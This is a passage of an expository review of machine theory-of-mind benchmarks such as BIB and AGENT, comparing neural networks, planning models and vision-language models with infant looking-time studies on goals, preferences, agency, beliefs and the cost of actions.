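In another experiment with ToMnet, each agent preferred one of four objects and planned the best route to it, with a small penalty per step. ToMnet could often predict from one past episode which object an agent would seek next. When a fifth of the agents had a high penalty per step, and so usually went to the nearest object, ToMnet learned to account for this. It predicted that an agent that had gone out of its way for an object would do so again from any starting point, but that an agent that had taken the nearest object would probably take a nearby one again.

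A network can learn about preferences and effort from behavior alone, but ToMnet was tested on agents from the same populations it was trained on. Gandhi and colleagues argue that such a test can't show how flexible the learning is, which is why BIB's test scenes differ from its training scenes. On *AGENT*, a model based on ToMnet did worse than the planning model BIPaCK, especially when the test scenes differed most from the training scenes.

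### The six networks

All six networks summarize the familiarization trials and combine the summary with the current moment of the test trial.

| Network | What it sees | How it summarizes familiarization | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging cloner (2021) | Video frames and the agent's movements | Averages randomly chosen moments, ignoring their order | The agent's next movement |
| Recurrent cloner (2021) | Video frames and the agent's movements | Reads each trial in order | The agent's next movement |
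| Recurrent video network (2021) | Video frames | Reads each trial in order | The next frame |
| Video transformer (2022) | Video frames | Compares the parts that changed most with the start of the test trial | The agent's next position and the next frame |
| IRENE (2024) | BIB's data files and the agent's movements | Reads a graph of the scene at each moment | The agent's next position |
| Next-frame transformer (2024) | Video frames | Reads one randomly chosen trial | The next frame |

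Gandhi and colleagues built the first three. "Cloner" refers to behavior cloning, which trains a network to predict an agent's next action. A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. They also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the agent's distance from its goal, but it did no better than cloning.

The other three networks use transformers, which have a mechanism called attention that compares any part of the input directly with any other part. These comparisons take a lot of memory, so the video transformer by Hein and Diepold divides each frame into a 21 by 21 grid of patches and keeps only the three patches that changed most. This discards little information, because usually only the agent moves.

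IRENE, by Bortoletto and colleagues, turns each scene into a graph. Every agent, object and wall is a node with a type, position, color and shape, and the links between nodes represent relations such as "next to". Li and colleagues trained their next-frame transformer on BIB's background episodes and on episodes for some new social tasks.

### Scores by task

The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent. A network's surprise score is its largest error in the test trial, except in the column marked "mean error". Li and colleagues describe the next-frame transformer's score only as the prediction error on each video.

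| Task | Averaging cloner | Recurrent cloner | Recurrent video network | Video transformer | Video transformer, mean error | IRENE | Next-frame transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 80.8 | 82.1 | 48.5 | 73.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 49.2 | 49.1 | 74.9 | 50.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 85.5 | 89.8 | 85.8 | 78.9 |
| Efficient agent, old path repeated | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 98.1 | 96.0 |
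| Efficient agent, paths of equal duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Inefficient agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 34.1 | 29.5 | 85.7 | 80.4 |
| Instrumental action, no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 97.9 | 98.7 | 78.4 | 97.9 |
| Instrumental action, barrier out of the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 91.9 | 96.9 | 52.4 | 57.3 |
| Instrumental action, barrier in the way | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 64.2 | 82.1 | 83.5 | 21.4 |

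For comparison, the planning model by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues scored at least 94.9% on every row.

Published figures for the same network sometimes differ. Bortoletto and colleagues give IRENE 74.9% on the multi-agent task in their main results but 79.4% where they compare it with altered versions of itself. Li and colleagues list 78.9% for the video transformer on the inaccessible-goal task, but their text gives 89.8%, as do Hein and Diepold. The 78.9% is probably a copying error, because Li and colleagues' own network also got that score.

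The choice of surprise score matters most when the barrier is in the way. In that case, the video transformer gets 64.2% of pairs right when its largest error is used as the score and 82.1% when its mean error is used. Frame-by-frame surprise scores are still used for newer video models. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), for example, uses them to test what such a model has learned about physical events.

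### Objects, places and nearness

On the preference task, the averaging cloner did much worse than guessing. In about three-quarters of the pairs, its prediction error was higher when the agent followed its usual object to a new place. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that it had learned to predict which place the agent would go to, instead of which object. They found this surprising because the preferred object's location varied during training. The network's design may be partly responsible for the result. In the test's familiarization trials, the agent always starts from the same spot and heads in about the same direction, and averaging many moments preserves that direction.

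The two recurrent networks scored near chance. In about 70% of trials, they predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, and always predicting the closer object would score about 50% on this task. Both networks had made accurate predictions on episodes held out from training, so Gandhi and colleagues suspect that the longer test trials caused the low scores. In the preference training, both objects are right beside the agent, and a trial lasts only a few frames. In the test, the agent has to cross the grid, so the network must find the same information in a much longer sequence.

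When Stojnić and colleagues trained new copies of these networks, the recurrent cloner's error on the preference training was about ten times the averaging cloner's. In those runs, the recurrent cloner may not have learned to track preferences at all.

The video transformer and the next-frame transformer did much better. Attention may help because it lets the network directly compare the end of a familiarization trial, where the agent is beside its chosen object, with the test scene. To check which parts of familiarization the video transformer relied on, Hein and Diepold removed one patch at a time and measured how much the model's surprise changed. The most influential patch came from the last two frames in 52.6% of cases.

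The video transformer did almost equally well with one familiarization trial as with all eight, and the next-frame transformer uses only one. One trial is enough because the agent makes the same choice every time. These scores therefore don't show whether either network could weigh conflicting evidence, such as an agent choosing the heart in six of eight trials.

Attention alone isn't enough to score well. IRENE also uses a transformer to read the familiarization trials, and it gets the identity and position of every object from BIB's data files, yet it scores 48.5%. Bortoletto and colleagues tested four altered versions, which scored between 48.2% and 50.7%. IRENE may lose the information about which object the agent reached when it averages everything in a scene into a single vector, but this is untested.

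### Binding a preference to an agent

Five of the six networks scored close to chance on the multi-agent task, and the training episodes help explain why. A training episode can have two objects or two agents, but not both, so "this agent prefers the heart" and "agents in this episode prefer the heart" fit all of the training equally well. As with the ball that was always on the left, only an inductive bias can favor the first explanation.

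The video transformer sometimes had trouble even telling the agents apart. Hein and Diepold found that in 27.9% of cases it redrew the new agent as the familiar one in the frames it predicted.

IRENE is the exception, at 74.9%, and Bortoletto and colleagues conclude that it can bind preferences to specific agents. This is doubtful because IRENE scored at chance on the preference task, and a network that can't identify one agent's preference can't bind that preference to the agent. An altered version of IRENE that received only the relations between neighboring things scored 98.2% on the multi-agent task, but 49.8% on preference and less than 40% on both versions of the efficient-agent task. Its multi-agent score therefore seems unlikely to reflect a nearly perfect ability to track what each agent prefers.

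IRENE may score well simply because it makes smaller errors when an unfamiliar agent appears, since the new agent is always in the ending labeled "expected". Gandhi and colleagues describe trials that could test this, in which both agents go to the original agent's usual object. The new agent's choice should be more surprising in these trials. If IRENE still made smaller errors with the new agent, its high score wouldn't reflect an understanding of preferences.

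### Choosing the only object within reach

All six networks scored well above chance on the inaccessible-goal task, including those that failed the preference task. A network can do this without having learned what the agent prefers. Suppose one object is a step to the left, at −1, and the other is a step to the right, at +1. A network that minimizes squared error and treats the two objects as equally likely goals will predict the average, 0. Its error is then 1 whichever way the agent goes. If walls enclose the left object, the network predicts +1, and its error is 0 when the agent goes right. The benchmark scores this as correct because the error is lower with the walls.

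Stojnić and colleagues suggest much the same explanation for the recurrent video network. That network's score fell from 74.0% to 61.7% when Gandhi and colleagues used new shapes for the agents and objects, and to 40.0% in three-dimensional versions of the scenes. Even in the original scenes, the network often predicted that the agent would go to the enclosed object.

The video transformer's predictions fit this explanation too. Hein and Diepold used entropy to measure how widely it spread its final prediction over the grid, with higher values meaning less certainty. Average entropy was 1.47 when both objects were within reach and 1.10 when walls enclosed the preferred one. It was 0.58 in training episodes with a single object, so the walls did not remove all of the network's uncertainty. Since this network also did well on the preference task, knowledge of the agent's preference may account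 for part of its score.

### Efficient and inefficient agents

Every network scored above 92% on both versions of the efficient-agent task. It requires the least combining of skills in new ways, because the single-object training episodes already show agents taking short routes around walls.

The training contains no inefficient agents, so nothing in it teaches a network that agents can differ in efficiency. The recurrent video network scored 50.1% on the inefficient-agent task, meaning that an agent's history made no consistent difference to the network's surprise. The video transformer was usually more surprised by a detour from an agent that had always taken detours than by one from an agent that had not.

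Hein and Diepold examined the video transformer's internal activity to see why. Activity in its early layers, which process the familiarization trials, differed between the two agents, but the difference almost disappeared in later layers, so the network ended up treating the agents much the same. Hein and Diepold attribute the small remaining difference to uncertainty about a kind of agent that was new to the network. They also argue that the network's response is closer to what babies expect than BIB's answer key is, but the infant evidence on this point is weak.

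It is less clear why IRENE and the next-frame transformer scored above 80% without training on inefficient agents. The version of IRENE limited to neighboring things scored 99.7% even though it got most efficient-agent pairs wrong, so a high score here doesn't require a general expectation of efficiency.

Two papers also disagree about how the original networks treated agents that had been inefficient. Gandhi and colleagues write that the networks wrongly expected even these agents to act efficiently. Stojnić and colleagues, who trained new copies, report that the networks did not expect such agents to become efficient. The published results don't explain the conflict. The two groups used different pairs of endings, but Stojnić and colleagues' pairs contrasted a detour with an efficient path, so a network that expected every agent to be efficient should still have been more surprised by the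 detour.

### Keys that vanish too soon

In the instrumental-action training, the agent and the key are both inside the green barrier, so the agent needs only a few steps to fetch the key and use it. Gandhi and colleagues point out that trips to the key and lock are a small share of what the network has to predict. Learning that agents go to objects therefore reduces a network's average error a lot, while learning what the key is for reduces it only a little. Their three networks learned to expect the agent to go straight to the object, which is wrong when the barrier is in the way.

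The video transformer does better overall on the instrumental-action task, but its predicted frames show that it hasn't learned how the key works. Hein and Diepold found that it usually predicts that the key will vanish on the agent's first step, even when the agent hasn't reached it. In 47% of cases, it at least partly predicts that this step will take the agent to the key's position, although the key is usually far away. It also often predicts that the barrier will vanish toward the end of the trial, even if the agent never uses the key.

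Each of these predictions would have been correct in training. The key was always right next to the agent, so the agent collected it on the first step. The rules "the key vanishes at the start" and "the key vanishes when the agent collects it" therefore made the same predictions until the test moved the key. Similarly, the barrier had always disappeared by the time the agent reached the object. The mistakes lower the network's score less than one might expect, because its surprise score uses only the error in the agent's position.

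The next-frame transformer learned a different shortcut. Li and colleagues show that it predicts the barrier will begin to fade before the agent reaches the lock. They think it has linked the fading to the number of frames that have passed. In the test, the agent has farther to go, so the barrier is still in place when the network predicts it will be gone. Because the network predicts whole frames, this error adds to its surprise score. The error occurs in the ending labeled "expected", where the barrier blocks the object. If the paired ending has no barrier, the network can't make the same error there. This may be why it scores 21.4%, far below chance.

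IRENE shows nearly the opposite pattern. It gets 83.5% of pairs right when the barrier is in the way, but only 52.4% when the barrier is present but not in the way. Bortoletto and colleagues take this as a sign that IRENE relies less on the rule of going straight to the object. That seems right, but IRENE hasn't learned when the key is unnecessary either, since an observer who understood the key would succeed in both cases.

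Hein and Diepold also tested whether the video transformer tracks the important parts of a scene, by training simple linear models to read the positions of the agent, goal, key and lock from its internal activity. The agent's position was especially easy to recover in some layers, and the key's and lock's in others. They conclude that the network has learned to track these categories without instruction. However, a position can be present in a network's activity without being used correctly in its predictions, as the vanishing keys suggest. The agent also spends much of each trial waiting at the lock, so a linear model that seems to read the lock's position may partly be reading the agent's.

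### Comparing the networks with babies

Stojnić and colleagues compared new copies of the three original networks with 11-month-olds who had watched the same videos. For task k, let m_k be a network's average surprise at the unexpected ending and b_k the babies' average looking time, both in standard deviations from the average for that task. The overall difference between the network and the babies is:

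error = √{[(m₁ − b₁)² + … + (m₆ − b₆)²] / 6}

| Compared with babies | Error |
|---|---|
| Recurrent video network | 0.297 |
| Recurrent cloner | 0.319 |
| Averaging cloner | 0.492 |
| Baseline that is never surprised | 0.143 |

The baseline scores zero on every task, yet its scores are closer to the babies' than any network's are. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that the networks have little in common with babies. That may be true, but this measure is poor evidence for it, because an indifferent model will score close to the babies whenever their responses are small.

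When every m_k is zero, the error is the typical size of the babies' response, 0.143 standard deviations. On any one task, a network can beat this baseline only if its response is in the same direction as the babies' and less than twice as large. Suppose the babies' average is 0.15. A network that strongly predicts the right ending and scores 0.60 has an error of 0.45. One that weakly predicts the wrong ending and scores −0.10 has an error of 0.25. A network that scores zero has an error of 0.15, lower than either.

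Babies' averages are small partly because their attention wanders, and a model of goal attribution shouldn't copy that. The babies also showed no reliable difference on four of the six tasks, so a model that scored near zero on those tasks was bound to fit their results well.

The babies' averages are also imprecise, with a standard error of roughly 0.08 each, as implied by the test statistics that Stojnić and colleagues report. Even a model that perfectly matched how babies in general respond would therefore have an error of about 0.08 against this sample, not far below the baseline's 0.143. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance, and it doesn't include the three transformer-based networks.

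Bortoletto and colleagues later plotted IRENE's responses beside the babies' and described the two sets of responses as generally aligned on four tasks. The babies showed a reliable difference on only one of those tasks, the efficient-agent task, which every network passes.

A better comparison is whether the networks respond in the same direction as babies on preference and efficiency, the two tasks where babies showed an expectation. The video transformer and the next-frame transformer get most pairs right on both tasks, while the other four networks fail on preference. Both transformers needed tens of thousands of training episodes. The babies saw eight familiarization trials per task, although they had also spent 11 months watching people.

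## Can machines tell agents from objects and read social goals?

The neural network that Li and colleagues tested on these questions did poorly. It did not distinguish self-moving shapes from pushed ones as infants do, and its predictions did not account for what agents could have seen. Some recent vision-language models, which take images or video together with text, predict different behavior for a walking girl and a pushed ball. But several of the tests rely on infant findings that are contested or unpublished.

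### How infants recognize an agent

Woodward's babies attributed goals to a hand but not to a mechanical claw. However, Luo and Baillargeon reported in *Can a Self-Propelled Box Have a Goal?* (2005) that 5-month-olds also attribute goals to a self-moving box. And babies don't always attribute goals to a human hand. Biro, Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *The role of behavioral cues in understanding goal-directed actions in infancy*, describe studies in which babies formed no expectation about a gloved hand or a hand that dropped onto the toy knuckles first. But 6-month-olds did attribute a goal to the dropped hand when it also moved the toy to another place.

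Babies can attribute a goal to an object that adjusts its path efficiently to obstacles, even when they can't see what started it moving. Csibra, Gergely and colleagues (1999), in *Goal attribution without agency cues*, showed 9- and 12-month-olds an object that flew in from off the screen, passed just over a column and landed beside a target. The column's height varied, and the object's arc always matched it. Once the column was gone, babies looked longer at the old arc than at a straight path. In a control condition, the column hung in the air and left the direct route open. The arc still matched the column's height, but babies formed no expectation, so the adjustment seems to matter only when it makes the movement efficient.

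Babies in that experiment could have assumed the object was moving itself. To rule this out, Biro and colleagues showed 42 twelve-month-olds a circle that moved only when another circle hit it. The babies still looked longer at the needless arc. In *Twelve-month-old infants rationally attribute goals to inanimate objects*, Huang, He and Chiang (2025) showed 48 babies a circle that jumped over an obstacle to reach a toy. These babies also looked longer when the circle later went to a new toy, whether it had started by itself or a rod had launched it.

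Self-propulsion matters more when the movement is ambiguous. In a second experiment by Biro and colleagues, 83 twelve-month-olds saw a circle roll straight to a target with nothing in the way. For half of them, the circle moved as soon as another circle hit it. For the rest, it moved half a second later, as if by itself. In the tests that followed, babies who had seen the delay looked longer when the circle hopped over empty space than when it jumped over an obstacle or bumped into one, though only in some test orders. Babies who had seen the immediate launch looked about equally at all three, so they did not seem to expect even a pushed circle to bump into an obstacle.

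Babies also use contingent response, which is when a thing reacts to what others do. In a 1998 study, 12-month-olds turned to follow a faceless furry object that had beeped and flashed in reply to their own sounds and movements. The cue is weaker when babies only watch. In Beier and Carey's *Contingency Is Not Enough* (2013), an object beeped in reply to an experimenter. The experimenter's actions varied, but the timing of the replies stayed the same. The 12- and 13-month-olds treated the object as an agent in only some conditions, apparently depending on whether the exchange looked social.

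These cues can also pick out different objects. When one disc chases another, the chased disc turns unpredictably, as self-propelled things do, while the chaser keeps adjusting its path to reach a goal. A machine that identified agents only by unpredictable movement would detect the chased disc and miss the chaser.

### The eight tasks and the network's scores

Li and colleagues arranged their tasks in four pairs. The two tasks in a pair look similar but differ in one fact that should change the prediction. Each task has 1,000 episodes in BIB's format. They tested only the next-frame transformer on the new tasks, partly because most of the earlier models follow a single agent. The transformer's training included twelve new kinds of background episode.

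| Task | What happens | Ending labeled expected | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation, social | An agent approaches one of two others, which later make different movements | It copies the one it approached | 38.6% |
| Affiliation, instrumental | The same, but copying that movement would also take the agent to an object | It does not copy the one it approached | 50.2% |
| Goal, agent | A shape starts by itself and always goes to the same object | It goes to that object in its new place | 40.8% |
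| Goal, object | A spinner sets the shape moving, and it always hits the same object | It goes to the other object in the old place | 53.5% |
| True belief | An agent sees another agent move its goal object to a different room | It goes to the new room | 97.5% |
| False belief | The agent is away when the object moves | It goes to the original room | 2.4% |
| Helping | One agent removes a barrier for another, and a third does nothing | The helped agent approaches the helper | 60.7% |
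| Hindering | One agent blocks another with a barrier, and a third does nothing | The blocked agent approaches the bystander | 58.3% |

The pairs can reveal a network that ignores whether the agent saw the object move. If such a network favors the new room in 80% of episodes, it will score 80% on true belief and 20% on false belief. Its two scores always add up to 100%, however strongly it favors one ending.

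### A self-moving shape or a pushed one

In both goal tasks, a spinner turns constantly. In the agent version, the shape sits a short distance from the spinner and starts moving by itself. In the object version, it moves only after the spinner touches it. In both versions, it hits the same object on the same side in every familiarization trial. At test, the objects trade places, and a gray square hides the shape's starting point and therefore what sets it moving. The network has to use the familiarization trials to determine whether the shape moves by itself.

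The network's surprise score was lower for the old place in 59.2% of pairs with a self-moving shape and 53.5% of pairs with a pushed one. An observer who attributed goals only to agents would instead expect the old place less often from the self-moving shape than from the pushed one.

This is a surprisingly poor result for a network that scored 73.7% on BIB's preference task, where the objects also trade places. The network receives only every 25th frame, so it may miss the moment when the spinner touches the shape. That could explain why it failed to distinguish the two cases, but not why it stopped following the object.

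The infant evidence supports the label for the agent version better than the label for the object version. When rods and claws replaced the hand in Woodward's experiments, babies generally looked about equally at both outcomes, so they did not expect the rod or claw to go to the old place. An observer who responded like them would score about 50% on the object version, close to the network's 53.5%. The findings about launched circles also show that 12-month-olds can still attribute a goal to a shape that has been pushed. However, those circles cleared obstacles efficiently, and the shape in this task has no obstacles to clear.

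Adults expect a pushed object to end up in the same place again. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, showed 200 adults one short video each. In half of the videos, an actor such as a girl or a dog went to one of two objects. In the others, a pendulum pushed something like a ball toward one of the two objects. The two objects then traded places, and viewers chose between two pictures of what might happen next. A revised version of the paper also reports how eight vision-language models answered 100 questions of each kind. The table gives the share of answers in which the actor went to the same object as before, calculated from the published accuracies.

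| | Self-moving actor | Pushed actor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 75% | 19% | 56 points |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85% | 12% | 73 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 10% | 53 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 42% | 42 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37% | 6% | 31 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 50% | 3 points |
| Qwen VL Max | 48% | 51% | −3 points |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 40% | −5 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41% | 53% | −12 points |

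The top four models clearly treat self-moving actors differently from pushed ones, while the bottom four, which are older or smaller, barely distinguish them or do so in the wrong direction. A model can make this distinction and still have low accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 got only 37% of the questions about self-moving actors right, significantly fewer than adults, because it usually chose the old place, but it chose the old place far more often for pushed actors.

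However, a model could succeed by recognizing that a girl is alive and a ball isn't, without using their movement. The plain shapes in Li and colleagues' tasks rule out this shortcut.

Treger and Ullman also trained two networks on still frames from similar scenes, giving only one of them a label of "animate" or "inanimate" with each actor. With 320 training examples, the labeled network reached perfect accuracy and the unlabeled one about 80%. In a harder version, the input to both networks showed whether the actor moved by itself. The network that first learned to classify actors by this cue, and then to predict where they would go, was almost always right. The network that learned only the prediction reached about 60%, rising to 85% with much more data.

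It's unsurprising that the label helps, since it indicates which of two rules the network should apply. The unlabeled network's errors suggest that the hard part is discovering that there are two kinds of actor.

### Companions, helpers and hinderers

On the social version of the affiliation task, the network's errors were usually larger when the agent copied the one it had approached. Li and colleagues don't explain why. The network's score of 50.2% on the instrumental version isn't very informative, because an observer with no expectation would get the same score, and babies may have no expectation either.

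The contrast between these two versions comes from unpublished research that Elizabeth Spelke described in a 2022 book. Babies aged 7.5 to 13.5 months were surprised when an agent didn't act like its group, but had no expectation when the action involved touching an object and changing its color. Yasuda and colleagues later found a similar contrast in 15-month-olds, but they tested the reverse inference, from copying to approaching, so their study supports a link between copying and affiliation but doesn't confirm the prediction the network had to make. They also can't tell whether babies thought the agent only wanted the object or can't see copying as social when an object is involved.

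The network did somewhat better on helping and hindering. Its two scores add up to 119%, more than the 100% it would get by always predicting an approach to the agent that had acted. In one hindering episode, it correctly predicted an approach to the bystander but drew the agent arriving at the wrong corner. Li and colleagues think this happened because agents in the related training episodes always started near the top of the grid.

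The network's design may also have lowered these scores, because the network receives only one randomly chosen familiarization trial. In some of these trials, an agent reaches its goal while the others watch, so the trial doesn't show who will later help or hinder.

The infant evidence for these labels is indirect. Li and colleagues cite studies of which characters babies prefer, rather than whom they expect the helped agent to approach, and ManyBabies 4 did not find that babies prefer helpers. *Young Children’s Understanding of Helping as Increasing Another Agent’s Utility* distinguishes recognizing an agent's goal from understanding help. In one experiment, 24 twelve-month-olds looked longer when an agent took a needless detour after a helper had cleared its path, so they had understood what the agent wanted. But a related experiment found no support for the idea that babies this age understand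 helping as making the other agent better off.

### Where an agent thinks the object is

In the belief tasks, an agent first goes to an object it can see in one of two rooms. It keeps going to that room in later trials, even when gray screens hide the object. In the test, a second agent carries the object to the other room, either in front of the first agent or while that agent is away. The viewer sees the move in both cases, so the correct prediction depends on tracking what the first agent saw.

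The network scored 97.5% on true belief, the highest of its eight scores, but only 2.4% on false belief. In both kinds of episode, it predicted that the agent would go to the object's real location about 97.5% of the time. Whether the agent had seen the object move made almost no difference, so the high true-belief score isn't evidence that the network understood the agent's beliefs. The network had at least learned to follow the object instead of repeating the old path. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have no notion of false belief, or may not understand that the screens block an agent's view.

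A person who made this mistake would be assuming the agent knew everything they knew. Psychologists long thought children outgrew this assumption at about three and a half. Torabian and Grossman describe newer studies that suggest an earlier age, including one in which 13-month-olds looked longer when an animated caterpillar acted against its false belief. Researchers still disagree about whether looking longer shows an understanding of belief. The false-belief label is clearly right by adult standards, but a model that fails the task doesn't necessarily lack an ability that every one-year-old has.

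### Social goals that depend on physics

Agents in these tasks rarely push or pull each other, but they do in the 500 animations that Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026) made for *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*. Two trapezoids of different sizes and strengths move circles around walls, sometimes together and sometimes against each other. Two hundred adults watched 100 of the animations. They chose the right goal 78% of the time and correctly judged whether the agents were friendly, neutral or adversarial 89% of the time.

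Scenes in which both agents wanted the same circle in different places were hard for models. A graph neural network trained on the animations got none of the relationships right in these scenes. It often mistook a tug-of-war for cooperation, in which two agents attached to one circle also move together. An inverse-planning model called SIMPLE got 91% of the relationships right (95% confidence interval 72% to 100%). For each guess about the agents' goals, relationship and strengths, SIMPLE simulates the scene with a planner and a physics engine, then checks how closely the result matches the animation. It identified 59% of the goals in these scenes, compared with 76% for people.

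Ying and colleagues also tested a version of SIMPLE without physics. When the agents had unrelated goals, this version was good at classifying them as neutral toward each other but identified only 35% of their goals. Without physics, it couldn't determine whether an agent was strong enough to push a particular circle, information that can rule out a goal.

SIMPLE's probabilities correlated with people's answers at 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relationships. The other models, including the vision-language model Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations below 0.6. Ying and colleagues suggest that Gemini's weak grasp of physics partly explains its lower correlations. SIMPLE's designers gave it a physics simulator for this kind of world, so it did not have to learn physics from video.

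## Can machines infer how much an agent values a goal from what it pays?

Machines can work out which of two goals an agent values more from how much effort the agent makes to reach each, at least in simple animations. On AGENT's version of this task, the planning model BIPaCK got about 95% of pairs right. A neural network did about as well as a single adult after training on the same types of trial, but scored at chance on a type it hadn't trained on. The task is based on experiments with 10-month-olds, and both versions test whether the observer can tell which goal the agent values more, not how much more.

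### Paying more for one goal than another

In Woodward's reaching experiment, the hand chose one toy over the other. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (2017), Liu, Ullman and colleagues asked whether babies can also infer a preference when an agent goes to two goals equally often but works harder for one of them.

The animations showed a circle and two targets, a square and a triangle. In each familiarization event, one target jumped and made a noise. The circle turned and started toward it, but a barrier fell in the way. The circle looked up at the barrier, then either said "Mmmm!" and jumped over it or said "Hmmm…" and went back.

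To reach one target, the circle jumped a low barrier but refused a medium one. To reach the other, it jumped the medium barrier but refused a high one. *What's worth the effort* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), an earlier conference paper on the first two experiments, gives the heights as 1, 6 and 10 units. Babies watched six familiarization trials containing all four events, so the circle accepted and refused each target equally often. It also made the same sounds for both. In the test, the targets stood at equal distances on flat ground, and the circle approached one.

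Two further experiments used ramps and gaps instead of barriers. The three ramps were equally long but had angles of about 12, 39 and 64 degrees. The gaps had different widths, and the babies first saw a ball roll into each gap and shatter.

| What made one target costlier | Babies | Looking time when the circle chose the less valued target | Looking time when it chose the more valued target | p |
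|---|---|---|---|---|
| A higher barrier | 24 | 28.4 s | 21.8 s | .019 |
| A steeper ramp | 24 | 30.9 s | 27.1 s | .015 |
| A wider gap | 32 | 23.1 s | 17.5 s | .018 |

The p-values for ramps and gaps are one-tailed, so they cover only differences in the predicted direction. Doubling them to compare with the first p-value gives about .03 and .04. Across all 80 babies, the effect was 0.42 standard deviations, somewhat larger than the average of 0.29 in Kunin and colleagues' pooled analysis. The researchers fixed the sample sizes and analyses in advance for all three experiments and preregistered the third.

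Babies could have responded to something simpler than effort, such as speed or path length, but no single feature that the experiments controlled can explain all three results. A jump over a higher barrier, for example, takes more effort but also follows a longer path at a higher speed. All three experiments kept the duration of the movements equal. The barrier experiment also kept horizontal distance equal, the ramp experiment kept path length and speed equal, and the gap experiment kept jump height equal.

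Risk is another possible explanation, besides effort. In *Dangerous Ground*, Liu, Pepe and colleagues (2022) asked 19 adults about jumps over gaps, and the adults judged jumps over wider gaps to be both more tiring and less likely to succeed. So the babies may have thought the circle was taking a bigger risk for one target, at least in the gap experiment. They would still have been inferring how much the circle valued the target, but from the risk it took rather than the effort it made.

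A baby might also have inferred the preference from the medium barrier alone, since the circle crossed it for one target and refused to cross it for the other. That baby wouldn't need to compare barriers of different heights. Liu and colleagues considered this explanation for their 2022 version of the experiment and reported evidence against it.

The ramp result is the least secure. In the conference paper's analysis, babies who first saw the circle choose the less valued target looked longer at that choice (28.7 seconds) than at the other (20.0 seconds). Babies who first saw it choose the more valued target looked about equally long at both (34.6 and 34.7 seconds). This analysis was exploratory, and the barrier experiment showed no such order effect.

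### Reward minus cost

The theory behind these experiments is the naive utility calculus, which Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016), in *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, set out as an account of how people explain one another's actions. It states that people assume agents try to maximize utility:

U = R − C

R is the reward the agent expects from reaching a goal, and C is the cost of the actions needed to reach it. The agent chooses the plan with the highest utility and does nothing if every plan's cost exceeds its reward. An observer who assumes this can predict actions from rewards and costs, or infer rewards and costs from actions. The theory is "naive" because it describes what people assume about decisions. Real decisions, especially economic ones, often depart from it.

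Suppose an agent crosses a wall of cost 3 to reach A but refuses a wall of cost 5. It crosses a wall of cost 1 to reach B but refuses a wall of cost 3. Each crossing sets a lower limit on the goal's value and each refusal sets an upper limit:

3 < R(A) < 5  and  1 < R(B) < 3

The limits show that the agent values A more, even though it reached each goal once and refused each goal once, so that counting choices alone would suggest it liked them equally. If the agent can then reach both goals without effort, an observer should expect it to choose A. The babies saw this pattern.

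Some choices reveal more than others about how much an agent values a goal. If the agent had only crossed the wall that takes 1 unit of effort to reach A, the value of A could be anything above 1. Crossing a wall that takes more effort rules out more values, as does refusing to cross one that takes little.

Liu and colleagues tested computer models against their own results and those of three earlier studies: Woodward's reaching experiment, the 1995 barrier experiment, and the 2017 experiment in which the barrier became lower. Only a model that combined an abstract cost with an abstract reward explained them all. Liu's *Précis* (2021), a summary of the doctoral thesis that included this work, describes the simpler models that failed. One measured cost by path length, which can't explain the ramp result because all the ramps were equally long. Another measured reward by how often the agent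 chose a goal, but the agent chose both targets equally often. A third kept cost and reward separate. This is useful evidence against those three models, but other models could also explain such a small set of results.

### When the agent sometimes makes mistakes

Real agents sometimes refuse a wall that is worth crossing or cross one that isn't. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues allow for this with a Boltzmann policy, as in the planning models described earlier. If refusing has a utility of zero, the probability that the agent crosses is:

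P(cross) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R − C))]

The agent crosses a wall of cost 3 for a goal worth 4 with probability 0.73 when β is 1, and 0.95 when β is 3. Seeing the agent cross therefore makes it less likely that it values the goal below the wall's cost, but no longer rules this out.

For A, the observer multiplies the probability of crossing the first wall by the probability of refusing the second:

P(choices | R) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R − 3))] × 1 / [1 + exp(−β(5 − R))]

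The table shows what an observer should conclude from the same four choices if all values were equally plausible beforehand.

| Rationality parameter β | Probability that A is worth between 3 and 5 | Probability that A is worth more than B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 78% |
| 3 | 77% | 96% |
| 10 | 93% | Over 99% |
| Infinite | 100% | 100% |

The ranking is more robust than the estimated values. When β is 1, A's value is more likely to be outside the original limits than inside, but A is still probably worth more than B.

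Seeing the same choice repeated also becomes informative. A perfect chooser would make the same choice every time, so repeats would add nothing. With β at 1, seeing each of the two choices about A six times raises the probability that A is worth between 3 and 5 from 43% to 87%. If A were worth much less than 3 or much more than 5, the agent would probably have chosen differently at least once.

### Do babies use costs to predict choices?

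Observers who use the naive utility calculus should also be able to reason in the other direction and predict that an agent will choose the easier of two equally rewarding goals. Schlingloff, Tatone and colleagues (2020) tested this with 10-month-olds in *Do Infants Think That Agents Choose What's Best?* An agent jumped over a high wall to reach a banana on one side and over a low wall to reach one on the other. In the test, both bananas were available.

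The 24 babies in the first version looked for 29.9 seconds on average when the agent jumped the high wall and 27.1 seconds when it jumped the low one (p = .216). The researchers then removed the sound effects, which might have kept drawing the babies' attention back. In that version, 24 new babies looked for 21.0 seconds at the high jump and 25.5 seconds at the low one (p = .29). Together, the two experiments provide no good evidence that babies expected the agent to choose the low wall.

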